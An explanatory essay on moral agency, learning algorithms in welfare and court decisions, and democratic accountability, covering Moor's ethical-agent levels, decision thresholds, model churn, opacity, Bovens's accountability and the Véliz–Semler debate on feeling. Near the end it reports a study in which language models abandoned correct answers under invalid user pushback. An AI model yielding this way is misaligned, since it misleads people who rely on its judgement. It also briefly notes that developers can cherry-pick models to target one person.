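# Human moral agency, learning algorithms and democratic accountability

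## What are a moral agent, a learning algorithm and democratic accountability?

Welfare offices, courts, banks and hospitals increasingly use software trained on past cases to decide, or nearly decide, matters that once required a person's judgement, such as which benefit claims to investigate, which defendants to hold before trial and whom to refuse a loan. This raises old questions in moral philosophy, about what sort of being can act rightly or wrongly, and in politics, about who must explain a decision to whom. These debates need more precise meanings of "agent", "decide" and "accountable" than everyday usage provides, and "accountable" also has at least two technical meanings.

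### Moral agents and moral patients

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold morally responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being that someone can wrong. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is only a patient, because people can wrong it but nobody blames it for crying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) uses the terms more simply. The agent is the person or group that acts, and the patient is whoever or whatever the action affects. In that sense, a claimant who loses her benefit is clearly the patient of the decision, but it is harder to say who the agent was.

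Philosophers have used "moral agency" in several senses. Semler (2025) reviews some of them in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, which argues that moral agency does not require consciousness. For Vinit Haksar, moral agents are those we expect to meet the demands of morality; they have duties and are open to praise and blame. For Gary Watson, they are those who can act "effectively and competently in moral matters". Nomy Arpaly writes about the praise or blame that particular actions deserve and does not define the agent. An ordinary adult has duties, is open to blame and is competent in moral matters, so the loose usage does little harm except in cases where some of these features are present without the others.

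Susan Wolf invented such a case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* retells. JoJo is the son of an evil dictator, and his upbringing has made him the same sort of sadistic tyrant. He acts on his desires and is happy to have them. Presumably he has a duty not to torture his subjects, but he cannot see that torturing them is wrong. Wolf argues that it may therefore be unfair to hold him responsible. Other philosophers think he can be blamed because his cruelty still expresses his own judgement of what his subjects are worth.

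Whether or not JoJo is guilty, his case helps distinguish three things that "this system is a moral agent" might mean: that it has duties, that it deserves blame, or that it gets moral questions right. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A program that answered every question in an ethics exam correctly would have shown only competence. Semler's definition of a moral agent, a genuine source of moral action, is more demanding because it requires both acting from moral reasons and being responsible for the action.

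James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed four levels of ethical agent in 2006 in preference to a yes-or-no test. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) explains them for general readers. At the lowest level are ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. Even a digital watch counts if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, has to pay out the right amount and often limits how much a customer can withdraw in a day. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in many kinds of situation and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example of these from fiction, using Isaac Asimov's robots and their three laws. Full ethical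 agents also make ethical judgements, but they have consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something) as well. Normal adult humans are the prime example.

An agent on the ladder can still behave badly. Moor counts a home computer as an implicit *unethical* agent if a virus has made it send spam. He also imagines a program that compares dates but stores only the last two digits of the year. It did good until 2000 and harm afterwards, even though nobody had changed it.

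A program that scores benefit claims for fraud is certainly an ethical impact agent. If its builders limited how far its error rates may differ between ethnic groups, it is also an implicit ethical agent. It doesn't qualify for a higher category because nothing in it weighs one moral consideration against another. Language models, which produce text in answer to text, are harder to place. Moor called explicit ethical agents futuristic, but Semler accepts that some existing AI systems use concepts, even moral ones, accurately and appropriately, while leaving open whether they really possess those concepts. Moor had already conceded in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) that the step from implicit to explicit may in some cases be a matter of degree.

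Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects to the whole ladder, arguing that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. This seems right for the watch, since "the watch has effects" leaves nothing out. The ladder works better as a list of what designers and regulators have to consider, and it still has that use. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, reassesses it against the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. Moor also distinguished competence from permission. A robot might be perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she could still justifiably want to choose it herself.

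### How a learning system decides

A learning system is software that derives its way of deciding from data instead of following rules a person wrote. Body mass index, by contrast, is a fixed formula, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A clinic could treat everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes. Somebody chose that formula and cut-off, and a patient with a calculator can check the result. A learned score would instead be calculated from records of many people's heights and weights and whether they have diabetes. For someone 1.76 metres tall who weighs 68 kilograms, the score would be the share of people in the records with that height and weight who have the disease. The example comes from *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan.

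A large table would be enough for two measurements, but with fifty, most combinations never appear in the records, so the system has to generalise from the cases it has. Engineers start with training examples, which pair the facts of past cases with their outcomes. They choose a measure of error, called a loss, that penalises each wrong guess. A learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a model to make the penalties over the training examples as small as it can. The finished model turns the facts of a new case into a score, often a probability. The office investigates claims that score above a chosen threshold and pays the rest.

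People make choices at every one of these points, including what counts as an outcome. COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates for American courts whether a defendant will offend again, is meant to measure reoffending. But as the philosopher Robert Long points out in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), it only has data on rearrests. A welfare model trained on old investigations has a similar problem, because it learns what investigators found in the files they opened.

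A hypothetical welfare office has 10,000 claims, of which 200 are wrong. Its model flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct claims | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All claims | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Of the 650 people the model flags, 490, or about three quarters, did nothing wrong. The model catches 80% of wrong claims and flags only 5% of correct ones, but correct claims are so much more common that 5% of 9,800 is more than 80% of 200. Some of the other 160 people will have made an honest mistake on a form, so even fewer of those flagged are cheats. Overall accuracy doesn't help here, because a useless model that never flagged anybody would be right about 98% of claims, while this one is right about 9,470, or 94.7%.

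Suppose the office raises the threshold, and the model flags 100 of the wrong claims and 98 of the correct ones. That spares 392 people a needless investigation but lets another 60 wrong claims through. No amount of data can settle whether this is an improvement, because the answer depends on how bad it is to investigate an innocent person and how bad it is to pay out money in error.

Long gives the arithmetic for the simplest version of the problem. Let *a* be the harm of investigating a correct claim, *b* the harm of missing a wrong one, and *p* the probability that a given claim is wrong. Flagging the claim has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *a*, and leaving it alone has an expected harm of *p* × *b*. Flagging is therefore better exactly when

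$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The threshold is one half if both errors are equally bad, and one tenth if a missed wrong claim is nine times as bad as a needless investigation. We can also use the formula to infer from a threshold how an office weighs the two errors. In the original example only about a quarter of the flagged claims were wrong, so if the scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold cannot have been higher than about 25%. If the office weighs expected harms, whoever chose that threshold judged, perhaps without noticing, that one missed wrong claim is at least as bad as three needless investigations.

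Leaving the software on its default setting is also a judgement. The common practice is to flag cases at a probability of one half, which *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) treats as a convention without a clear principle behind it. That threshold makes sense when the two types of error do equal damage and the model is correctly specified. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) sets out a design that makes the choice explicit. The model and its scores stay fixed, and the people who run the system assign weights to missing high-risk cases, intervening needlessly and treating groups unequally. Different weights can produce different thresholds, so the same scores can lead to different people being investigated.

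Long does not think the formula settles the matter. Needless detention arguably violates a defendant's rights as well as harming him, it can hurt his family, and moral theory has no agreed way to weigh rights under uncertainty. Errors can also fall unequally on different groups. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as high risk. Long shows that such a gap must appear whenever a score is equally reliable for two groups, the threshold is the same for both, and one group has a higher rate of rearrest. To close the gap, a court would have to detain white defendants at scores at which it released black defendants. Long concludes that the gap is not unfair in itself. Many people dispute this, and setting a threshold means acting on one ethical position or the other.

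### What retraining changes

Offices retrain their models as new records come in. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) studies how this affects individuals. Predictive churn is the share of cases that get a different answer after an update. Suppose the old model is right 90% of the time and the new one 91%. At best, the new model keeps every correct answer and changes only the 1% of answers that it corrects. At worst, the two models err on entirely different people, so answers change for the 10% the old model got wrong and the 9% the new one gets wrong, or 19% in total. For 10,000 claimants, an update that raises accuracy by one percentage point could therefore change the answers for anywhere from 100 to 1,900 people.

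Churn can be this large because many different models fit the same records about equally well and still disagree about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), the model an office ends up with depends partly on things like the composition of the dataset and randomness in training. The paper also describes how a dishonest developer can exploit this by training many models that perform respectably and keeping the one that gives the desired answer about one chosen person.

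*From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles* (2026) reports on a system that ranks 414,093 care providers for fraud review. The developers rebuilt the ranking for three successive quarters and compared the top thousand names. The overlap, as a share of all the names on either list, was 21.1% and then 22.6%, so only about 350 to 370 of each thousand remained the next quarter. Much of this turnover may reflect what providers actually did, since the ranking does not learn from known frauds and was designed to react to each quarter's events. But it is hard for a provider to tell whether its position changed because of its own behavior or because the ranking is unstable. When a legislature changes an eligibility rule, it produces a dated amendment, whereas a provider can join or leave this list without any official having changed a rule.

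### Opacity, and the case of language models

A system is opaque when the people concerned cannot find out why it produced a given output. One cause is secrecy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the maker of COMPAS treats its workings as proprietary, and the judges who used its scores did not fully understand how it calculated them. A court order or a better contract could end such secrecy, but opacity caused by complexity is harder to remove. The code that trains a model contains nothing about benefit claims, and what the model has learned is stored in numbers, sometimes millions of them, that have no meaning individually. A system can also be opaque to one person and not to another. An engineer may be able to work out which facts raised a score when the claimant and the official who signs the letter cannot.

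Some learning systems are simple enough to inspect, and opaque ones do not always perform better. Long cites a finding by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid that a model with only two inputs, age and number of prior arrests, performs about as well as COMPAS.

Language models are learning systems too. Developers fit them to enormous amounts of text, using a loss that penalises bad predictions of the next piece of text, and then train them further to give the kind of answer the developers want. A language-model agent is a program that lets such a model take actions, for example opening a file, searching a register or drafting a letter, and feeds the results back to it until the task is done. An office that gives its claims to an agent may have no score to check or threshold to adjust. It writes instructions in ordinary language, such as "refer any claim that looks inconsistent", and the wording and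 the training together determine the balance between suspicion and leniency. That balance is still a value judgement, but it is much harder to find than the single number in the invented office. The agent may also treat the same file differently on two runs.

### Accountability and the democratic chain

"Accountability" began as bookkeeping. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, follows others in tracing it to 1085, when William I required England's property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Today the authorities account to the citizens instead. The word also has such positive associations now that it can mean almost any virtue in a government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens therefore defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct,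 the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Each part of the definition excludes something. A press release is not accountability, because nobody in particular can question it. Publishing a model's code or error rates is not accountability either. Bovens regards transparency as a prerequisite that may give a forum the information it needs, but it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any forum. Consulting the public beforehand is valuable but different, because accountability looks back at what the actor did. The definition includes possible consequences because without them an explanation is only information that someone chose to offer. These consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but are still very effective at getting redress, and an official who has to explain a blunder on television has already faced a consequence.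 Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which is what people have in mind when they praise an agency for being open and fair. An agency can have the virtue for years even if nobody can call it to account.

Forums include courts, auditors, professional tribunals and pressure groups. Accountability is democratic when it runs through a chain of forums that ends with the voters. In a parliamentary system, voters delegate power to parliament, which delegates most of it to ministers, who delegate much of theirs to civil servants. Accountability runs in the opposite direction. Civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters at the next election. Everyone in the middle is both an actor and a forum. A minister, for example, questions her officials so that she can answer parliament.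 Voters are only a forum, since they answer to nobody, and the officials who carry out the policy are only actors, since they have nobody below them to question.

The chain passes explanations upwards, so it works only if someone at the bottom can explain the decision. A caseworker who rejects a claim on her own judgement can say what she saw in the file, but if she rejects it because a model flagged it, she can only report the flag. According to the online course Ethics of AI, algorithms are "causal factors" behind decisions but are neither moral nor legal agents, so the model cannot take her place as the actor. In the course's example of parking control in Amsterdam, software scans for violations, while a human inspector makes the final decision and takes responsibility for it. Without the inspector, either the organisation is responsible or nobody is, which is the worry behind the phrase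 "responsibility gap".

### Three senses of responsibility

Moral philosophers use "accountability" in a different sense. Gary Watson distinguished it from attributability in 1996. An action is attributable to a person when it comes from her own values and so shows something about her. Holding her accountable goes further. It means making demands on her and responding adversely if she fails to meet them, which raises the question of whether the demands are fair. David Shoemaker added a third concept, answerability, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability her judgement, and accountability her regard for others.

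If a caseworker turns down claimants with foreign names, her refusals reveal a contemptuous streak (attributability), and one can ask her for her reasons (answerability). She has also failed to give the claimants the regard she owed them, so they may fairly resent it and demand better (accountability, as philosophers use the word). Shoemaker thinks these three need not occur together. A mother may go on caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him to be worthless. Her care reveals a great deal about who she is, but Shoemaker thinks it is pointless to ask her to justify it, because it does not rest on reasons.

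Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replies to Shoemaker that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Smith argues that the mother does have reasons, which lie in the history she shares with her son. A woman who had given up her son at birth and never seen him again would presumably not feel the same. For Smith, what Shoemaker calls accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others. She admits she sees no way to rationally settle their disagreement over cases like the mother's. The disagreement matters little for decisions about benefits or bail, since both treat answerability as real and tie it to a judgement about reasons that somebody made.

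Someone can be accountable in the institutional sense but not the philosophical one, or the reverse. A minister may have to account to parliament, and even resign, over a letter that she never saw and that no one would blame her for, while the official who wrote it may deserve blame but never appear before any forum. Bovens's sense is the relevant one in the study of government, and "answerability" is the better word for being open to a fair demand to justify what one did.

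An example from Smith also shows the difference between answerability and opacity. "Why are you so short?" can be a request for an explanation, which genes or childhood diet might supply, but it makes no sense as a demand that someone justify her height. A claimant who asks "Why did you flag me?" can be requesting an explanation or demanding a justification. Suppose an engineer traces her score to three changes of address in two years. The system is no longer opaque to her, but this explanation doesn't settle whether three changes of address should count against anyone, and she still needs someone to ask about that.

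## Does acting for moral reasons require feeling?

A caseworker who restores a woman's benefit because the woman cannot feed her children without it acts for a moral reason. A program might restore the same benefit based on the same facts. Whether the program also acts for a moral reason depends on what it takes for a fact to be someone's reason, and some philosophers think this requires the ability to feel. If they are right, software that feels nothing cannot become a moral agent by becoming more accurate.

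### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Philosophers normally use zombies to argue that consciousness is something over and above the physical body. In *Moral zombies*, the Oxford philosopher Véliz (2021) uses them to ask whether a being without feelings can be a moral agent. A moral zombie would give to charity, protect the vulnerable, betray friends and threaten strangers, all without empathy or guilt. It could do good and harm, but so can a hurricane, so that alone would not make it a moral agent. Véliz thinks we cannot make sense of it as one. She thinks the same of algorithms, which match us at some tasks but, on the evidence she sees, feel nothing.

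Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, and not merely do what those reasons happen to recommend.
2. A fact is a reason for someone only if it matters to her, so acting for moral reasons requires valuing things.
3. Only a being that can feel can value anything.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons, and they are not moral agents.

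By feeling, Véliz means sentience, which is at minimum the capacity for pleasure and pain. This is narrower than phenomenal consciousness, since a being might have neutral experiences, such as seeing a square, and never enjoy or suffer anything. She admits she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she cannot prove it of rocks either, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks software feels.

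Engineers call a lot of software "autonomous", which makes it sound like an agent. Véliz therefore takes eight meanings of the word that Nomy Arpaly found in the philosophical literature and asks whether each would work as a test of moral agency.

| Sense of "autonomy" | What it means | Véliz's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Personal efficacy | Getting by without other people's help | Tornadoes manage this |
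| Independence of mind | Thinking without other people's influence | Chess computers do so in a sense, and they are poor candidates |
| Right to self-determination | A claim to run one's own life | Protects moral agents but does not make anyone one |
| Authenticity | Acting on one's true convictions | Someone who imitates others is still a moral agent |
| Self-identification | Recognising one's desires and acts as one's own | A calm person who screams at a partner one day is still a moral agent |
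| Heroism | Living up to an ideal, such as Stoic calm | Most competent adults would fail |
| Self-governance | Deciding how to act by one's own values | Relevant, and algorithms lack it |
| Reasons-responsiveness | Recognising reasons and acting on them | Relevant, and algorithms lack it |

Self-governance requires reasons-responsiveness, because a creature that cannot understand reasons cannot govern itself in any way that matters to morality. Véliz imagines a robot that offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping because it has been instructed to. She says the strain in the stranger's arms is not a reason for the robot, because it has no desire to relieve the strain and no idea what aching arms are like. People can program an algorithm to act differently, but they cannot persuade it to. Her real-world example is the software that American for-profit colleges use to find customers, which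 looks for people in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. A human recruiter might come to think this work shameful and leave, but the software cannot consider whether it should be doing the job.

Véliz's argument rests mainly on the claim that valuing requires feeling. She describes sentience as a kind of moral laboratory. When we consider doing something that would injure a person, we remember what injury is like, perhaps flinch, and hold back. We need to have felt some pain ourselves, though not necessarily the same pain (someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour). For something that has never felt anything, "values" can only be items on a list with numbers for their importance. It follows that James Moor's ranking of ethical agents has one level too many, because anything that could work out moral problems as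 his explicit ethical agents do would also be a full ethical agent.

Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering praise and blame, which he thinks are rational responses only to beings that can feel such things as pride and shame. Véliz also worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who designed and deployed them may escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful with the term "moral agent", but it is not evidence that valuing requires feeling.

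### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Véliz doubts that software could even imitate moral judgement reliably. A programmer who wants it to avoid causing suffering might give it a rule against making people cry, but that rule would wrongly forbid vaccinating children. The programmer can add exceptions, but the software will still be following a stand-in for morality and will go wrong whenever it needs an exception that nobody foresaw.

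The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser turned this kind of doubt into a general argument in their 2015 work on autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a human in control. John Danaher lays out their reasoning in the Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015). They argue that a weapon could exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement were codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles. Because they hold that it is not codifiable, they conclude that no weapon can exercise it.

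Purves, Jenkins and Strawser mostly argue that moral judgement cannot be codified. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtly someone drew up a moral code, there would be cases in which applying it mechanically would strike us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that general principles are part of moral judgement at all, arguing that each judgement responds to the particulars of its case. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser do not say what judgement needs in place of rules, which might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and intuitions until they fit each other. They need only the claim that no computer could have it, and for this they rely on Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of instructions could never capture the tacit knowledge in human decisions.

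They say much less to defend the claim that a machine needs a code. Danaher objects that a learning system could get its principles from examples, without anyone writing them down.

When McDowell argued that moral judgement is uncodifiable, he was talking about a code that a person could draw up and that someone without moral sense could then apply. Machines do not need a code of that kind, because learning systems work without one. A trained model could still be called an enormously long set of instructions, but counting it as a code changes what "codifiable" means. If the word means only that some computation could produce the right verdicts, McDowell's argument gives no reason to think moral judgement uncodifiable. Perhaps no computation could produce them, but that would need a separate argument. Danaher is wary of any such argument, since claims about what artificial intelligence cannot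 do in principle have often turned out false.

A machine that never acquires moral judgement may still do better than people who have it. Danaher imagines a human soldier who knows when it is right to attack but is slow and often misreads the scene, so he picks the wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine that understands nothing does so 5% of the time. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that this argument has some force, but they reply that the machine merely conforms to morality, while just war theory requires combatants to act for the right reasons. Their case therefore depends, like Véliz's, on what acting for a moral reason involves.

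### Semler's reply, capacity by capacity

Semler imagines building a robot with any capacity we like except phenomenal consciousness, and asks whether it would have to lack something that moral agents need. She examines four capacities and argues that the robot could have each of them. Since anything sentient is phenomenally conscious, a moral agent without consciousness would also lack sentience, and Véliz would be wrong that moral agency requires it. Semler does accept that a moral agent's information must be available to its memory and reasoning, but a zombie also meets that condition.

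A moral agent must be able to act, and on the standard theory an action is intentional if it has the right causal link to the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. None of these has to feel like anything. Someone who packs her passport for Zurich because she believes Switzerland is a country has no particular sensation of believing it. A teacher may want a marker to write on the board without feeling any desire for it, and intending to do something is largely a matter of having a plan to do it.

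The point about desire matters most here, because Véliz describes her own view as Humean. David Hume held that belief never moves anyone to act morally without some passion. But on the popular modern version of his theory, a state counts as a desire because it combines with belief to produce action, not because of how it feels. A robot could then desire that a stranger be well off, in the sense that it steers towards that outcome. Hume's claim therefore supports the view that moral action requires desire, but Véliz needs a further argument to show that it requires feeling. Her account of the moral laboratory describes how people come to care, but it does not show that nothing else could play the same role.

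Semler's examples show that a particular belief or desire can occur without any feeling. They don't establish that someone who has never felt anything could have beliefs and desires, because the teacher who has no sensation of wanting a marker still has plenty of other sensations.

A moral agent also needs moral concepts. Toddlers can act, but they aren't moral agents because they don't yet have these concepts. For Semler, having a concept takes more than using the right words. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary, and someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule from a convention. Concepts like pain are harder because they seem to include a feeling. Semler answers that we also have a third-person concept of pain, which we use when other people are hurt. A robot with only that concept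 would know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

The philosopher Rodogno disagrees. He imagines a blind woman with a device that tells her the light frequency of everything she touches. She can infer most of what sighted people infer about colour, but not what depends on how colours look, such as why one colour is calming. He thinks someone without moral emotions would have the same trouble with the concept "morally wrong". Semler replies that it is too strict to say the blind woman lacks the concept of red. She can learn that blue calms people, and might even work out that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red.

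The third capacity is reasons-responsiveness, which Semler divides into three abilities. Suppose a man can go home by a short path, injuring a bystander on the way, or by a longer one that injures nobody. He has to recognize that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as counting against the short path, and have what Semler calls regulative control, which means that his decision would change if the reasons did. If nobody were standing there, he would take the short path. Véliz says that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can "feel the pull of reason". Semler argues that humans usually respond to reasons this way, but that feeling isn't necessary for doing so. If we learned that someone had made a series of flexible and sensible moral decisions without any feelings influencing them, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. Feelings also mislead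 us, especially when our own interests are at stake.

### Hills's test of understanding

A person could respond to moral reasons by looking them up in a rulebook and understand none of it. So Semler adds moral understanding as a fourth capacity, and for this she uses an account by Alison Hills, who spelled out in 2009 what it takes to understand why something is so. Say that stopping a woman's benefit was wrong because she missed her appointment while in hospital. Someone who understands why it was wrong can do six things:

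1. follow the explanation when somebody else gives it;
2. give the explanation in her own words;
3. conclude that stopping the benefit was wrong, or probably wrong, on learning about the hospital;
4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, for instance about a man who missed his appointment because the office wrote to his old address;
5. supply the right explanation on learning only that stopping the woman's benefit was wrong;
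6. supply the right explanation in the similar case.

A good memory would be enough to explain the woman's case, but it would not be enough for the man's if nobody had discussed anything like it before. Nothing on the list mentions feeling. Semler concludes that this kind of understanding consists of reasoning and applying concepts to new cases, which a robot without feelings could do. Paulina Sliwa objects that Hills confuses understanding with being articulate, since people sometimes just know that something is wrong but cannot say why. Sliwa considers emotional experience important to moral understanding, but she also accepts that there are several ways to achieve such understanding, and Semler's argument needs only one that works without emotion.

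Véliz's best reply is that moral understanding needs a kernel of experience. A person need not have suffered every harm, but someone who has never suffered any cannot know what it means to harm someone. Semler doubts that this kernel adds much to moral understanding. Ordinary sadness doesn't teach anyone what depression is like, and a depressed person might fairly resent the suggestion that it does. People who have never been refugees can understand that being a refugee matters morally. We can't imagine what it is like for an octopus to suffer, but we understand why making it suffer is wrong.

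It is doubtful that these examples count against the kernel.

We understand that the octopus's suffering is bad because we assume it is something like our own worst moments, and a creature with no bad moments would have nothing to compare it to. Semler's examples show how far people can reason from a little experience, as Véliz claims. Semler grants that nearly everyone in her examples is conscious, that nothing that exists now has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her conclusion is to that extent speculative.

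She therefore claims less than her title suggests. She says defenders of the kernel need to explain why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad without having felt it. They also need to explain how a little acquaintance with pain could help anyone understand the rest of morality, including things like broken promises that need not hurt. Véliz has the beginnings of an answer about pain. It is much harder to see how Véliz would answer about unfairness, which makes up a good deal of what goes wrong in a welfare office.

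### What psychopathy and autism show

Philosophers have looked for evidence in autism and psychopathy. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that autistic people lack empathy but still deliberate and make judgements about morality, so moral agency cannot require empathy. Elisa Aaltola argued in 2014 that "empathy" covers two abilities. Cognitive empathy is representing what another person feels, and affective empathy is feeling some of it oneself. On the account that Aaltola relies on, psychopaths are good at cognitive empathy and poor at affective empathy, while autistic people are the reverse. If so, autistic people do not show that moral agency is possible without affective empathy, and Aaltola concludes that this is the kind that moral agents need.

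Véliz also discusses psychopaths. Some are highly intelligent and can accurately report what other people consider wrong, but they feel no guilt and hold no moral convictions of their own. Neil Levy argues that they are not full moral agents, and Véliz takes this as evidence that intelligence alone does not produce moral agency. To the objection that psychopaths are sentient, she answers that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and that moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, which depend on sentience, may also be necessary. She adds that the psychopaths who tolerate pain best tend to be the most callous, though this correlation could have several explanations.

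Semler thinks the case of the psychopath proves less than either of them supposes. The psychopath may be a bad moral agent, who understands morality but doesn't care to follow it. Or he may fall short of moral agency for a different reason, since psychopaths also have trouble governing their conduct rationally. The choice between these readings resembles the dispute over JoJo, the dictator's son, and the clinical facts alone are unlikely to settle it.

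Comparing autistic people with psychopaths may show which emotions help human beings to be moral, but it cannot test Véliz's claim about zombies, because both groups feel pleasure and pain. A test would need a creature that reasons about morality and feels nothing at all, and no human being is like that.

### Mind-less morality

Véliz and Semler agree that a moral agent has to act for reasons. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, drop even that. They propose a "mind-less morality" in which a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. An agent is anything with three properties:

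- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something has these properties depends on what they call the level of abstraction, the set of features we choose to observe. For example, a fraud model might retrain itself every quarter. At the level of a claimant who sees only one quarter's scores, the model is a fixed device that turns answers into numbers, not an agent. An engineer who watches it for a year sees it change its own rules, so at her level it may well be an agent.

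Morality then becomes a threshold on the observed features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Someone might decide, for example, that a fraud model must never flag more than 5% of correct claims in a month. A model that stayed within this limit for ten years and then exceeded it once would count as evil. That is an odd use of "evil", but the threshold would be a sensible rule for deciding when to switch a system off.

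The proposal is useful because it lets us discuss the harm that software does without first solving the problem of consciousness, and because it treats animals and organisations in the same way. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge its drawback, which is that it expands the class of moral agents to include artificial ones.

Critics think the proposal has a bigger drawback than that, because it changes what "moral agency" means. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, holds that concepts are tools, and that a good one brings out something important without hiding something else important. Calling artefacts moral agents brings out how much they shape what people do, but it hides the differences between them and us. Brey would rather call them "moral factors", a term that also covers speed bumps. Véliz objects to the split between being an agent and being responsible. On Floridi and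 Sanders's account, something is morally accountable if it is the source of a good or evil action, but it is responsible only if it also has the right intentions. Véliz replies that identifying someone as a moral agent is the same as treating her as a proper target of praise and blame.

Floridi and Sanders can define "moral agent" as they like, and Véliz's reply will not persuade anyone who accepts their definition. But conclusions about "moral agents" in their sense cause trouble when people use them to discuss who should answer for a decision. Calling the fraud model the agent behind a refusal does not give the claimant anyone to ask for a justification. Behdadi and Munthe find the debate stuck between the standard conception of a moral agent and functional ones like Floridi and Sanders's. They suggest asking instead how far artificial systems should take part in practices that normally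 assume moral agency.

The three properties of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability also settle less than they seem to. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, adopt the same three but conclude that current AI lacks even basic agency, which they attribute to a bacterium swimming towards food. They argue that AI systems pursue objectives set by their designers, while the bacterium is keeping itself alive. This adds a requirement that the system's goals be its own, which is not in the bare definitions of the three properties. They still think that a limited moral agent without consciousness may be possible one day.

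### Can anyone persuade a language model?

The algorithms Véliz had in mind in 2021 picked targets for advertisements or played chess, and nobody could argue with them, but people often argue with language models. Suppose a welfare office's model recommends stopping a woman's benefit because she has changed address three times in two years. A reviewer types that she moved to escape a violent partner, and the model now recommends paying her, although nobody has reprogrammed it or changed its parameters. If "you cannot persuade an algorithm" means that giving it reasons never changes what it does, the claim is false of language models.

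But a model can change its answer without being persuaded. If a comment that the woman has beautiful handwriting would have changed its recommendation just as readily, then the content of the reviewer's argument made no difference. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler 2025), an Oxford thesis, cites a 2023 experiment by Wang, Yue and Sun in which language models often gave up correct answers when a user pushed back, even with invalid objections. Those models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows what to check for. A model that responds to good reasons should hold firm against bad ones. It should return to its first answer if the reviewer admits to having mixed up two files. It should also treat the next person who has moved house for an innocent reason the same way, even if the reviewer describes the case in quite different words.

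A model that passed all these checks would have much of what Semler means by regulative control. Véliz could still say that the model had not been persuaded, because the woman's danger doesn't matter to it. She may be right, but her reason would now be that the model feels nothing and so cannot care. The contrast between persuading and programming was supposed to help show that algorithms don't respond to reasons. With a model like this one, it can help show that only if we already accept that responding to reasons requires feeling.

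Another of her claims holds up rather better. She argues that no reason could convince an algorithm to give up the goal it was built for. An argument may change the model's judgment about the woman without leading it to reconsider whether the office should be hunting for fraud in this way. The change may not last either, since the model may need the same argument again for the next file. A person with amnesia can still be convinced by an argument, so forgetting does not show that the model was never persuaded, but it does bear on whether the model can commit itself to anything.

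### From possible agents to present ones

Semler's article is about whether artificial moral agents could exist. It holds that cash machines and simple chatbots are not moral agents, and that a real artificial one would be far more advanced. Anyone who cites it to show that an office's language model is a moral agent must also show that the model has the four capacities.

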